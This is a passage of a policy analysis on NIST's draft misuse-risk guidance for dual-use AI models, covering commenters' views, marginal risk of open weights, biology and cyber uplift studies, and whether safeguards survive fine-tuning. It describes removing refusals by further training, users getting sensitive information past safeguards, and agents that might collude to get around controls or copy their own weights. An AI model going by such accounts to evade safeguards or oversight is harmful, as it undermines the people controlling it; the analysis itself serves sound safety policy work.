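SIIA's label, aspirational, would have described the science accurately. But neither the label nor a call for more research would have told a developer with a finished model and no reliable test whether to publish or wait. AISI suggested leaving a larger margin of safety when a risk is uncertain. Schuett and colleagues put the burden on the developer of a very large model to show that releasing it was safe. Both approaches favor waiting in doubtful cases, which would delay some harmless models.

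Commenters from different camps also agreed that AISI had paid too little attention to AI agents, systems that pursue goals through a series of actions with little instruction. Princeton CITP warned that an agent might find a software flaw and carry out a whole attack without human help. Schuett and colleagues added that one agent's writing might not show evidence of misuse, because the harm could come from its actions or from several agents interacting. The Center for Data Innovation was similarly concerned about misuse spreading through networks of agents.

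### How much to disclose

The Federation praised AISI for asking developers to document every practice. SIIA feared that companies would expose themselves to lawsuits by publicly describing their models' risks, and that attackers could use the descriptions. AISI had told developers to leave out details that would endanger the public or make safeguards ineffective, but SIIA thought this exception was too broad to be useful.

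Schuett and colleagues proposed a partial solution in which companies would send some information directly to the government. If a company privately warned officials that it was about to release a model that greatly improved criminals' hacking skills, they could strengthen defenses. This would protect sensitive details, but outside researchers still could not check the company's claims.

AISI told developers to protect users' privacy while monitoring for misuse, but acknowledged that some safeguards might reduce privacy. EPIC thought AISI had not taken privacy seriously enough. Users of an open model can avoid this monitoring by running the model on their own computers.

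### How far the first developer answers for others

The AI Alliance objected most strongly to AISI's focus on the initial developer. It feared that developers would have to "micromanage" independent businesses that used their models. It argued that the risk depends heavily on the use, since a model's bad summary of a restaurant's lunch menu matters much less than a bad summary of potential terrorist threats. The initial developer can't foresee every use, whereas the business that builds the application knows what it is for. The Alliance therefore wanted AISI either to advise everyone involved or to limit the initial developer's role to risks that the developer is uniquely able to reduce.

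SIIA made a similar argument about particular objectives in the draft, saying that measuring misuse depends on who uses a model and how, and that collecting information after deployment requires help from the businesses that deploy it. Stanford HAI also wanted guidance for these other groups, though it thought AISI's recommendations for developers were useful as they stood.

The lunch menu example is about honest businesses that might make mistakes, but AISI's draft was about deliberate misuse, where the person downstream may be the attacker and can't be relied on to reduce the risk. The AI Alliance's argument works only if somebody else is in a position to stop the attacker.

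Researchers at Princeton CITP wanted defenses at the "attack surface", the place where an attack would happen, such as a social media platform for disinformation or the software of critical infrastructure for hacking. They said a model's initial developer could help by giving people who maintain important software early access to the model, so that they could find and fix flaws first. The developer could also give platforms a tool to detect text written by its model. The researchers conceded that more sophisticated attackers could avoid such detection by using open-weight models.

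This division of responsibility is useful because developers can help defenders even when they can't control users. But developers have to warn maintainers before publishing the weights. If they do both on the same day, attackers can start looking for flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

Schuett and colleagues wanted the initial developer to do more about other people's products. It should plan for misuse of applications built on its model, include the businesses that build them in its protections for people who report problems, and set up two-way communication with those businesses. It should also consider restricting how they can alter the model. The developer of a closed model can enforce such restrictions through its own service, but once the weights are public it can do so only through a license. Schuett and colleagues also wanted these businesses to consider following AISI's advice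 themselves, and initial developers to choose responsible providers of computing power. They saw these duties as additions to the initial developer's own, whereas the AI Alliance hoped that other people's duties would replace some of the initial developer's.

The disagreement is easier to resolve if we separate users' decisions about what to do with a model from the developer's decision to publish its weights. An open developer can't control what each user does, so it makes little sense to demand that it monitor them all. But publishing is entirely its own choice, and its lack of control afterward is a reason to make that choice more carefully. If it knows that users can easily remove a safeguard, it can't reasonably count on that safeguard and then blame the user who removes it.

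It would be fair to hold a developer responsible for misuse that it could have foreseen and that its release made significantly easier. The developer isn't responsible for every crime that involves its model, because a criminal may have found equally good help elsewhere or used the model in a way that no sensible test would have revealed.

The AI Alliance accepted much of this, agreeing that open developers should identify the most important risks, red-team their models and train them to behave safely before release. But its pre-release suggestions did not cover the hardest case, a model that is still dangerous after these steps. AISI advised developers to modify, delay or cancel the release in that case, and the Federation also wanted firmer language about halting development.

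Part of the industry's resistance came from concern that the guidance might become law. SIIA warned that lawmakers had begun to build NIST's guidance into legislation, and gave Colorado's new AI law as an example. AISI asked developers to monitor misuse "where possible", for instance, and a developer of open models could follow that advice. If a state copied the practice into law without those two words, the same developer might be unable to comply. SIIA therefore wanted AISI to consider, before finalizing any practice, what would happen if a regulator made it compulsory. The Federation of American Scientists, by contrast, told AISI that voluntary guidance could not replace regulation.

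## NIST's second draft and the comments of 2025

The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) published the second draft of its guidance on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The new draft kept the seven objectives, reduced the practices from 21 to 20 and added three long appendices, so the guidance grew from about 20 pages to nearly 60, excluding notes.

NIST listed five main updates: more detail on evaluating models; new appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse; more emphasis on marginal risk; support for open developers; and advice for other actors in the supply chain. Four of these are easy to find in the text, but the support for open developers is harder to find because the second draft has no section on open models. AISI made the guidance easier for open developers to follow more by removing warnings about publishing weights than by adding advice on how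 to publish them safely.

### Marginal risk

In the first draft, AISI had asked for a comparison with other models and tools but did not use the term "marginal risk". In the second draft's section on scope, AISI wrote that the guidance applies to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces", called this the marginal risk, and cited NTIA's report on open weights. It used the term again in its advice on risk assessment. AISI made these changes in response to TechFreedom, the Princeton researchers and other commenters who had wanted more attention to marginal risk.

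A statement about scope applies to the whole document, but AISI's deployment advice refers to "residual risk", the risk that remains after the developer has added safeguards. If users can easily remove a new model's safeguards but an equally helpful model is already online, the residual risk may be high although the marginal risk is close to zero. A developer who reads only the deployment advice might delay the release, while one who starts from the scope might publish. AISI did not explain how to combine the two measures. It also did not add the statement Stanford HAI had requested, that its practices should not discourage open release when there is no evidence of marginal risk.

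AISI's definition is looser than NTIA's, which required separate comparisons with closed models, other technology and open models already in circulation. AISI told developers to account for tools "already available to threat actors", such as existing models. Read carefully, this wording rules out comparison with a closed model whose safeguards keep attackers from using its dangerous abilities. But a developer who read it hastily could point to any closed model of similar ability and conclude that its own model adds no risk.

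The Federation of American Scientists had wanted AISI to distinguish marginal risk from the total risk a model poses. AISI limited the guidance to marginal risk, which left the Federation's concern unresolved.

In the first draft, AISI told developers to weigh a model's potential benefits against the misuse risks when setting their limits. The second draft dropped that sentence. It asked developers to consider the costs and benefits of their planned safeguards, and to revise those plans if the model's expected benefits grew. CDT nevertheless praised the second draft for giving developers better guidance on weighing benefits against risks. It may have been referring to the new appendix on chemical and biological misuse, which sorted abilities by how much legitimate use they have, but the advice for other kinds of misuse became less explicit.

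### Publishing the weights

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Security | "Manage the risks of model theft" | "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)" |
| Decision to deploy | Deploy only if the risk is adequately managed; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | If the risk can't be adequately managed, decide whether to modify or delay |
| Weights, in the list of safeguards | Consider when it is appropriate to make them widely available | Consider offering the model through a programming interface first |
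| Monitoring | "Where possible"; find other methods if the weights are public | Make a plan that suits the way the developer deploys the model |
| Planned responses to misuse | For example, restrict access or strengthen safeguards | For example, strengthen safeguards or add new ones |

The new wording on security addressed Ball's concern that the first draft treated publication itself as a failure. The change was smaller than the new title suggests, because AISI had already limited its advice on theft to cases where secrecy was necessary. But developers now start by asking whether unauthorized access would increase the risk of misuse, and a company that has finished testing and is about to publish its model weights can answer no and move on.

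AISI removed the option of canceling a deployment. It had also suggested in its list of safeguards that a developer might "not develop the model at all" if nothing else was enough, but changed this to delaying development. This was close to the opposite of the firmer language about halting that the Federation had requested. AISI did keep the instruction to "adjust or halt" development when a model depends on secrecy and the developer can't keep it secure.

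This matters more for open models than for closed ones. Delay helps if the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards or if defenders use it to prepare. If users can always remove the safeguards and no defense is expected, the model will be as dangerous next year as it is now. The developer then has to decide whether to publish the weights at all.

The warning that nobody can take back published weights remained only in the list of safeguards. AISI cut the related warning about monitoring from its advice on deployment.

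AISI deleted the words "where possible" from its guidance on monitoring, which had protected developers who couldn't monitor users. It instead told developers to account for differences in deployment strategies, which still gives open developers some leeway, though less explicitly.

AISI also replaced its vague suggestion to find "other mechanisms". It now advised developers of models with public weights to maintain a way to learn of misuse, and to work with hosting platforms to deal with versions distributed to increase misuse. For example, if someone uploads a copy fine-tuned to help with phishing, the original developer can ask the platform to remove it. The AI Alliance had suggested letting users report harmful outputs, and it later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

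Several requests about open models had no visible effect. TechFreedom had wanted AISI to write separate guidance for open developers or specify which practices apply to them, but AISI did neither. Ball had asked for specific advice on making safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, but AISI again gave the subject one line. AISI also did not adopt proposals by Schuett and colleagues to ask open developers for extra precautions and to reserve the most demanding practices for the largest models. It wrote only that the way developers apply the practices may vary with their size and resources.

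### What happened to the other requests

AISI partly adopted another proposal by Schuett and colleagues, that developers should base release decisions mainly on what a model can do. It stopped asking developers to set a risk threshold for each threat and instead told them to match each worrying ability with measures to manage it. But it did not ask them to specify in advance how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection. Developers still decide how much risk to tolerate, so the first draft's main gap remained.

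Some of the other requests fared as follows:

| Request in 2024 | Who made it | Result in the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Organize the objectives by a model's lifecycle | IAPS | Same seven objectives, with a figure that matches them to lifecycle stages |
| Label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance is lacking | SIIA | No label, but a note that science may not yet allow developers to achieve every objective |
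| Publish the prompts and settings used in tests | Stanford HAI | Added to the suggested documentation |
| Provide a way to report incidents after deployment | Omaar | Reporting channels extended from employees to the public |
| Address networks of AI agents | Omaar | Agents discussed mainly in the cyber appendix; no advice on networks |
| Issue later guidance on misalignment | MIRI, Center for AI Policy | None promised; accidents remain outside the scope |
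| Consider how attackers exploit bias | EPIC | Not addressed |

### Other companies, agencies and users

In the first draft, AISI had mostly named the other parties who help manage misuse. The second draft gave eight groups a short entry each: computing providers, hosting platforms, businesses that adapt or deploy models, app stores and similar platforms, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies, and users. Hosting platforms, for instance, can adopt terms of service that reduce misuse and look for violations. A business that adapts a model can start from what the original developer disclosed about the model's risks, then review the rest of the guidance if necessary.

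CDT called these recommendations clear and actionable, which overstates how specific they are. For most groups, AISI named a task and referred them to the objectives it had written for developers. It didn't say what a hosting platform's terms should forbid, or how the platform should treat a model that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

The AI Alliance had hoped that giving duties to others would reduce those of the initial developer. AISI kept initial developers as its main audience and added duties for the other groups alongside the developers' own, which is closer to what Schuett and colleagues wanted.

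AISI also adopted an idea the Princeton researchers had promoted, which was to strengthen defenses where an attack would happen. It suggested that developers help security professionals fix weaknesses in infrastructure and help scientists improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Developers of open models can do both without controlling users.

### Testing for help with weapons

The first new appendix is a general guide to tests. AISI distinguished tests that resemble a real misuse task from easier or indirect ones, and explained what each can show. If a model fails at a task that experts consider much simpler than an attack, this is some evidence that it can't help with the attack, but success at the simple task is much weaker evidence that it can.

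For chemical and biological weapons, AISI suggested that developers consider three kinds of barrier that a model might help an attacker overcome. Technical barriers include the need for practical skill in working with a dangerous agent. Operational barriers include the need for equipment, money and staff. Motivational barriers include the belief that the project is too difficult, which a patient and encouraging assistant might weaken. AISI expected models to help more with technical barriers than with operational ones, such as acquiring specialized equipment.

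AISI described four kinds of test, in roughly increasing order of effort:

- large sets of questions with automatic scoring
- requests for practical guidance on a specific task, such as planning an experiment
- assessments by experts who question the model and judge its answers
- uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who don't

An uplift study can take place on paper or in a laboratory, where participants might work with a harmless virus that is technically similar to a dangerous one. AISI advised organizers to choose participants whose expertise matches that of the attackers of concern, and to allow time for repeated attempts, since people often improve after failing. It also told organizers to look closely at the best performers, because a few people who gain a lot from a model could be a serious risk even if the average result barely changes.

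Laboratory studies are expensive, so AISI suggested that smaller developers compare their models with ones already tested. In its example, a laboratory study has found that model A gives people enough help to synthesize a virus. If model B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory problems, its developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. The example is poorly chosen, because a model can be much less helpful than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. The comparison would be more convincing if the study had found model A harmless and B did no better on the questions.

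AISI left specialized biological design tools out of this appendix, although they had worried NTIA.

### Estimating the harm from cyberattacks

AISI came closest to quantifying marginal risk in the appendix on cyber misuse. It identified three ways a model can increase attacks: by letting attackers automate slow work, succeed more often, or carry out attacks that used to require an expert.

In its worked example, an attack takes ten hours and a model automates a task that takes up two of them. The attacker now needs eight hours per attack and can attempt five in a 40-hour week instead of four, an increase of 25%. If, for illustration, such attacks currently cost victims $1 billion a year, the model's marginal risk is $250 million a year. AISI warned that the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple. The additional targets may be harder to break into, which would make the increase smaller,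 but quicker attacks may also attract more attackers.

By the same arithmetic, if attackers can already download an open model that automates those two hours equally well, the new one adds nothing on this count. But the $1 billion figure would be based on past attacks, and many attackers may not have started using the older model yet. A developer who relied on that figure could attribute to its own model an increase that would have happened anyway.

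AISI recommended assessing rare disasters by multiplying the harm by the increase in its probability. It also suggested comparing a new model with publicly available ones in hacking competitions. A model that does worse than those is unlikely to be much better at finding flaws in real software, so a poor result is useful evidence for a small developer that wants to publish its model.

### Appendices written mostly for closed models

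The advice on measuring risk works equally well for open and closed models, but the advice on reducing it mostly assumes that the developer controls access. For chemical and biological misuse, AISI wrote that developers can manage many risks through "basic API restrictions and user verification systems". It suggested checking users' identities before giving them access to abilities with many legitimate uses, and checking their institutions as well for riskier ones. On cyber misuse, it recommended monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. Developers can't apply any of these measures to people who run a model on their own computers.

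AISI did suggest filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data, which an open developer can do. It warned that an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, but mentioned this only in connection with stolen weights. Anyone who downloads published weights can do the same, as someone did with Evo, the DNA model in NTIA's report.

The most useful suggestion for open developers is to let defenders use a model before attackers can, which the Princeton researchers had also suggested. AISI cautioned that many organizations install patches slowly, and that a significant number of old systems can no longer receive them. So even a long delay would leave some victims exposed.

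### The second round of comments

CDT called the second draft "a marked improvement" and said that AISI had taken up several themes from CDT's 2024 letter. A year earlier, CDT had sent NTIA one of the longest defenses of open weights. Its three remaining requests to AISI were about how developers manage risk, whether or not they publish model weights.

First, CDT wanted developers to consult independent experts throughout the process, including social scientists who study how criminals behave. AISI's first draft had told developers to rely on outside experts for red-teaming, but the second weakened this advice by making independence one of several factors to consider when choosing a team. Employees may have better access to sensitive information, as CDT acknowledged, but they also have an interest in the result. An independent check is particularly valuable before a developer publishes weights,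 because the release can't be undone.

CDT also asked AISI to explain the purpose of each document it recommended, since an internal record looks quite different from a report for outsiders. AISI had recently made one such purpose less clear. It had originally wanted developers to share information about their risk management with independent people who could publicly expose failings in that work, but in the second draft it asked developers to share the information "as appropriate" to advance the science.

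CDT's third request was that AISI recommend monitoring techniques that show developers only anonymous, aggregated information about what users type. AISI had told developers to protect users' privacy while monitoring them but had not said how. CDT noted that at least one major developer had begun to build such techniques. EPIC had raised the same privacy concern in 2024.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), dated one day before the deadline, concentrated on AI agents. Steve Kelly, the think tank's chief trust officer, asked AISI to add them to its list of challenges, because harm becomes harder to trace to anyone's intention when agents act on the results of one another's decisions. He also asked AISI to consider that a model might itself be an insider threat. AISI had used this term for dishonest employees, but a capable agent with legitimate access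 to a company's systems might depart from its instructions or cooperate with other agents to get around controls.

This would extend the guidance beyond misuse by people. It is close to MIRI's concern about models that copy their own weights, and Kelly conceded that research on it was underdeveloped. AISI could reasonably have covered the subject in a separate document, as MIRI had suggested in 2024.

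Kelly also thought the new lifecycle figure, which AISI had adapted from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, had overlapping stages that made it hard to see when a developer should act, and he offered a seven-stage version. He suggested adding a practice of regularly studying which cases of misuse developers catch, which they miss and why their responses fail. AISI already advised developers to check their detection systems from time to time, so the new practice would mainly add studying failed responses and sharing the lessons across the industry.

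### The order behind the draft is revoked

On 20 January 2025, five days into the comment period, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required NIST to write the guidance.

The revocation did not automatically cancel the draft. In the Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025), NIST had cited as its authority both the order and 15 U.S.C. 272, the federal statute that sets out NIST's general functions. AISI had also referred in the draft to the National AI Initiative Act and Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum. It had copied the order's definition into the glossary, so the terminology could survive too. NIST could therefore still finish the guidance, but the order no longer required it to.

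NIST kept the consultation open after the revocation. It updated its announcement two weeks later, on 4 February, and continued to invite comments until 15 March. Neither CDT nor the Institute for Security and Technology mentioned the revocation in its letter. Kelly offered companies reasons to follow voluntary guidance, including that it might help them win government contracts. That reason depends on what the government wants to buy, which a new administration can change.

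### An unfinished document

It is unclear whether NIST still intends to issue a final version. In late March 2026, a year after the deadline, NIST's page on the second draft still listed the comment period as open and announced neither a final version nor a withdrawal. The only later sign of activity is weak, because it is a company's description rather than a decision by NIST. A note added in March 2026 to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), an article on the website of the AI auditing company BABL AI, described the guidance as "an active and current initiative as of August 14, 2025".

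The status of NIST AI 800-1 in late 2026 is therefore unclear, as is whether NIST has moved any of its content into later guidance. Developers can still use the January 2025 draft as voluntary advice, but the institute that issued it has since changed its name and purpose, and NIST has not published a response on that page to the second round of comments.

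## How much misuse risk open release adds

By early 2025, NTIA and AISI had both adopted marginal (added) risk as their measure, and most commenters accepted it. But people who accept this measure can still disagree about what to compare a new open model with, and about whether the developer should publish or wait when evidence is missing.

### Six steps and two verdicts

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step framework for assessing how much risk open models add, and NTIA drew on it. The framework is adapted from threat modeling, which computer-security experts use to work out who might attack a system and how. The table shows how the paper applies the steps to two kinds of misuse.

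| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools exist; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
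| 3. Existing defenses | Layered security; rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Users can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person; documented victims |
| 5. Ease of new defenses | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Many models run on a phone or laptop, so withholding them is impractical; action against specially tuned models is feasible |
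| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and invest in them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for the images. The conclusion about software flaws depends heavily on the assumption about defenders, so a new generation of models could change it even if the framework stays the same.

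The framework also helps explain why researchers had talked past one another. Some found that open language models give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Others answered that the information is already on the internet. Both can be right, because the first group described a threat and the second described the risk that existed without open models.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. Six of the seven studies left out or only partly completed at least one step. Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that these gaps did not make the studies wrong, but said the studies were not enough on their own to show that open models add risk.

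The implications of such a gap depend on who has the burden of proof. Six incomplete studies are a reason to let developers publish if the government must show that a model is dangerous, but they don't help a developer who must show that its model is safe. The framework can't settle who should have that burden, and its creators didn't claim it could. They wrote that it offers no way to weigh risks against benefits and doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

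The paper's 25 authors included staff from GitHub, Hugging Face, CDT and Meta, all of which opposed limits in their letters to NTIA. That is a reason to check their verdicts, though they did criticize open models where they found clear evidence of harm.

### A baseline that rises with every release

In the second and third steps, Kapoor and colleagues considered a world without open models. NTIA's conditions for marginal risk also required a comparison with the open models people can already download, and some developers make the same comparison.

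In August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI compared them with existing open models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of those models. Once gpt-oss was public, other developers included it in their own baselines. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model from Meta with three models, including gpt-oss. Meta's model scored at or below their level, and the report concludes that open release is unlikely to add to the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection judged its own first release against 12 open models, including gpt-oss.

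The objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total risk of misuse starts at 100 and each of ten releases raises it by 5%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 5% to the existing risk, but the increases compound, and the total ends at about 163 (100 × 1.05¹⁰).

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment for governments, compares the gradual build-up of risk across releases to a frog failing to notice its water coming to a boil. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the previous one a "slippery slope". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, advises developers to check periodically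 whether many acceptable releases have added up to an unacceptable total.

One reply is that risk accumulates across releases only if each release adds some. Models that are no more useful to an attacker than one already online add no risk, however many are released. Risk can also fall between releases, because defenders repair software and laboratories improve their screening of orders.

This is right, but it assumes that developers can tell no increase from a 5% increase. On a test with 100 questions, luck in the choice of questions can easily move a score by several points. A developer whose model scores slightly higher than its rivals will call the difference noise and will often be right, but if ten developers do this, some of the differences will be real.

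A model that has a low marginal risk can still be unsafe, as NTIA recognized when it warned against distributing an unsafe model just because others exist. Comparing a release with the models already available shows whether blocking it would help, but not whether the total risk is acceptable.

The usual remedy is a fixed limit on the total. If the limit in the invented example is 120, the first three releases bring the total to about 116, and the fourth would raise it to about 122. The limit stops the slow rise, but the fourth developer has to hold back its model because of the first three releases, even though its own contribution is no larger than theirs.

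A fixed limit also needs a unit, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives a good reason to count harm in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. It leaves open whether a company's baseline should include its own existing models, or those it expects from competitors. If every company counts the models it expects from others, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still use different baselines, so two claims of low marginal risk may not mean the same thing.

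### Biology on a screen and in the laboratory

In July 2024, NTIA's view was that no model helped with biological weapons more than the internet did, which was consistent with the studies available then. Researchers at RAND and OpenAI had compared people who used a language model with people who had only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues summarized the results as showing that access to a model did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack. But the studies tested only planning and finding information, so they could not show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work.

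Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

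The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is no meaningful difference. People with AI succeeded more often at growing human cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could plausibly explain that gap. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

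So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is fair to conclude that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but not that they made no difference.

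The trial also provides no direct evidence about later models, and Hong and colleagues warned against using it as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and some barely used it. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but a real attacker would. The trial compared closed models with the internet, not open models with closed ones. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, which made the models somewhat more like open ones, but nobody had fine-tuned them for the work.

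A second study, also with models from 2025, had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave small samples of beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tests, and 47 people with a scientific background did the programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. They beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

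The two results are compatible if lack of knowledge is not what holds most beginners back in the laboratory. Someone who reads the right answer may still contaminate the cells. The contrast also suggests that high test scores are good evidence that a model can provide information a beginner lacks, but much weaker evidence that the beginner can use it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite safeguards. If users can easily get such information from closed models, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds less risk than it seems to. That added risk grows as closed developers get better at stopping misuse.

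Open models have come close to closed ones on tests of biological knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology questions. Reflection tested 13 open models, including Beam, on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. All scored between 48% and 61%. A score of 31% was enough to beat the typical expert, though the experts answered only questions in their own fields.

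Beam came first on that test, but only by a fraction of a point, and it ranked eleventh on two tests in which the model has to carry out a longer biological design task itself. Reflection rated the biological risk of releasing Beam as "Limited", meaning that the release does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. The scores are consistent with that rating, but also with a small advance that the tests can't detect. All 13 models in the ranking beat the experts, and a model's rank among them is no evidence of whether that level of ability is safe.

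NTIA's statement therefore no longer holds for what people can find out with a model's help. The best evidence on how much models help with hands-on work is a trial that found a modest and uncertain effect, using models that are now more than a year old.

### Cyber operations

The evidence on hacking relies more on tests of models and less on tests of people. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as good as possible at "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of cyber risk.

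This is stronger evidence than a comparison with other open models, because it includes a limit that doesn't change when a new model is published. If a model with abilities like o3's would not be very dangerous even without safeguards, neither would a weaker one. The conclusion depends on OpenAI having set its "High" level correctly, and it applies to one family of models in 2025. A contest also has a known solution, and a company's network may not have one.

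In 2026, Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for cyber operations, as it had for biology, and also had an outside firm, Irregular, evaluate the model's abilities. The rating again compares Beam with similar open models, so it can't show whether open models as a group have made attacks easier since 2024.

According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last. Some Z.AI staff helped write this account, and a cautious release is not a measurement of risk. But the release shows that a company can give defenders access to a leading model before attackers and still publish the weights.

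Since defenders can use open models too, Tse and colleagues thought the net effect would depend on whether defenses improve faster than attackers gain access to new abilities. Neither a contest score nor a ranking of models measures which is happening faster.

### Sexual abuse imagery

By February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could already cite several incidents in which people had used open models to make sexual images of real people. They also warned that AI-generated images of child abuse might overwhelm the police units that investigate them.

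NTIA agreed in July 2024 that open models had added to this harm. But a limit on large models would not have covered the small image generators responsible, which people already had on their computers.

Kapoor and colleagues thought it impractical to stop the models from spreading. They preferred action against versions tuned for abuse and against the sharing of the images. Even where the marginal risk is high, withholding weights may no longer be a remedy.

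The case supports the warning that proof of harm may come too late, because the documented victims appeared only after the weights were public.

### Whether safeguards can survive publication

All these estimates depend on what a model can do after someone has altered it. Tse and colleagues reviewed the research and found that most safeguards don't survive alteration. If they did, a developer could publish a very capable model that still refused to help with weapons. Further training can often undo a model's refusals with little effort, and it can also reverse the effects of methods meant to make the model forget dangerous knowledge. Businesses sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on ordinary data.

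Few people have the skill to remove a model's safeguards deliberately, but that offers little protection, because one capable team can post an altered model for everyone else to download. Developers therefore have to assume that even unskilled attackers will have a model with its safeguards removed.

Researchers are developing tamper-resistant training, which aims to make removing a safeguard cost nearly as much as training the model again. So far, these methods often fail against a determined attacker, and the usual tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. A developer that relied on a good test result could release a model it would otherwise have kept private.

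Filtering the training data has worked better. An attacker cannot recover knowledge of how to handle a dangerous pathogen if the model never learned it. Tse and colleagues cited recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example in documents. Researchers also don't know exactly which training material produces which ability, so a developer can't be sure it has removed the right texts. A model that knows little about viruses will presumably be less useful to honest virologists. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it.

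Developers don't always make full use of training-data filtering. Reflection filtered sexual content and personal details out of Beam's training data, but left filtering tailored to individual harms for future models. Reflection's main safety figures describe the model as released, which refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are useful to a business that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but they don't measure how Beam would respond after someone had trained it to comply with harmful requests.

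In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed that the safeguards would fail. They acted as attackers and tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. It remained less capable than o3 in both fields, which OpenAI cited as one reason for publishing the weights.

This is the most relevant kind of test for an open release because it measures the model attackers could have, rather than the one the developer offers. Its value depends on how well the testers carry out the attack. OpenAI's researchers know their own model and have plenty of computing power, so they are probably better at this than most criminals. But they had a deadline and only the methods of 2025, while people who download the weights can keep trying with later methods. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, as does any developer testing a model it hopes to release.

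### The measurements that are missing

Better evidence could settle much of the factual dispute, though governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. The studies so far suggest which measurements would help most.

The most obvious gap is the lack of a direct comparison between open and closed models. NTIA noted in 2024 that nobody knew how much easier it would be to alter an open model than to get around the safeguards of a future closed one. A trial could give one group of beginners only the internet, another a closed model with its safeguards on, and a third an open model that experts had altered to be as helpful as possible. The tasks would have to be harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, as in Hong and colleagues' trial.

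If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need a little over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That is about four times the size of the groups in Hong and colleagues' trial. A trial with easier tasks would need fewer people but would provide weaker evidence about a real attack.

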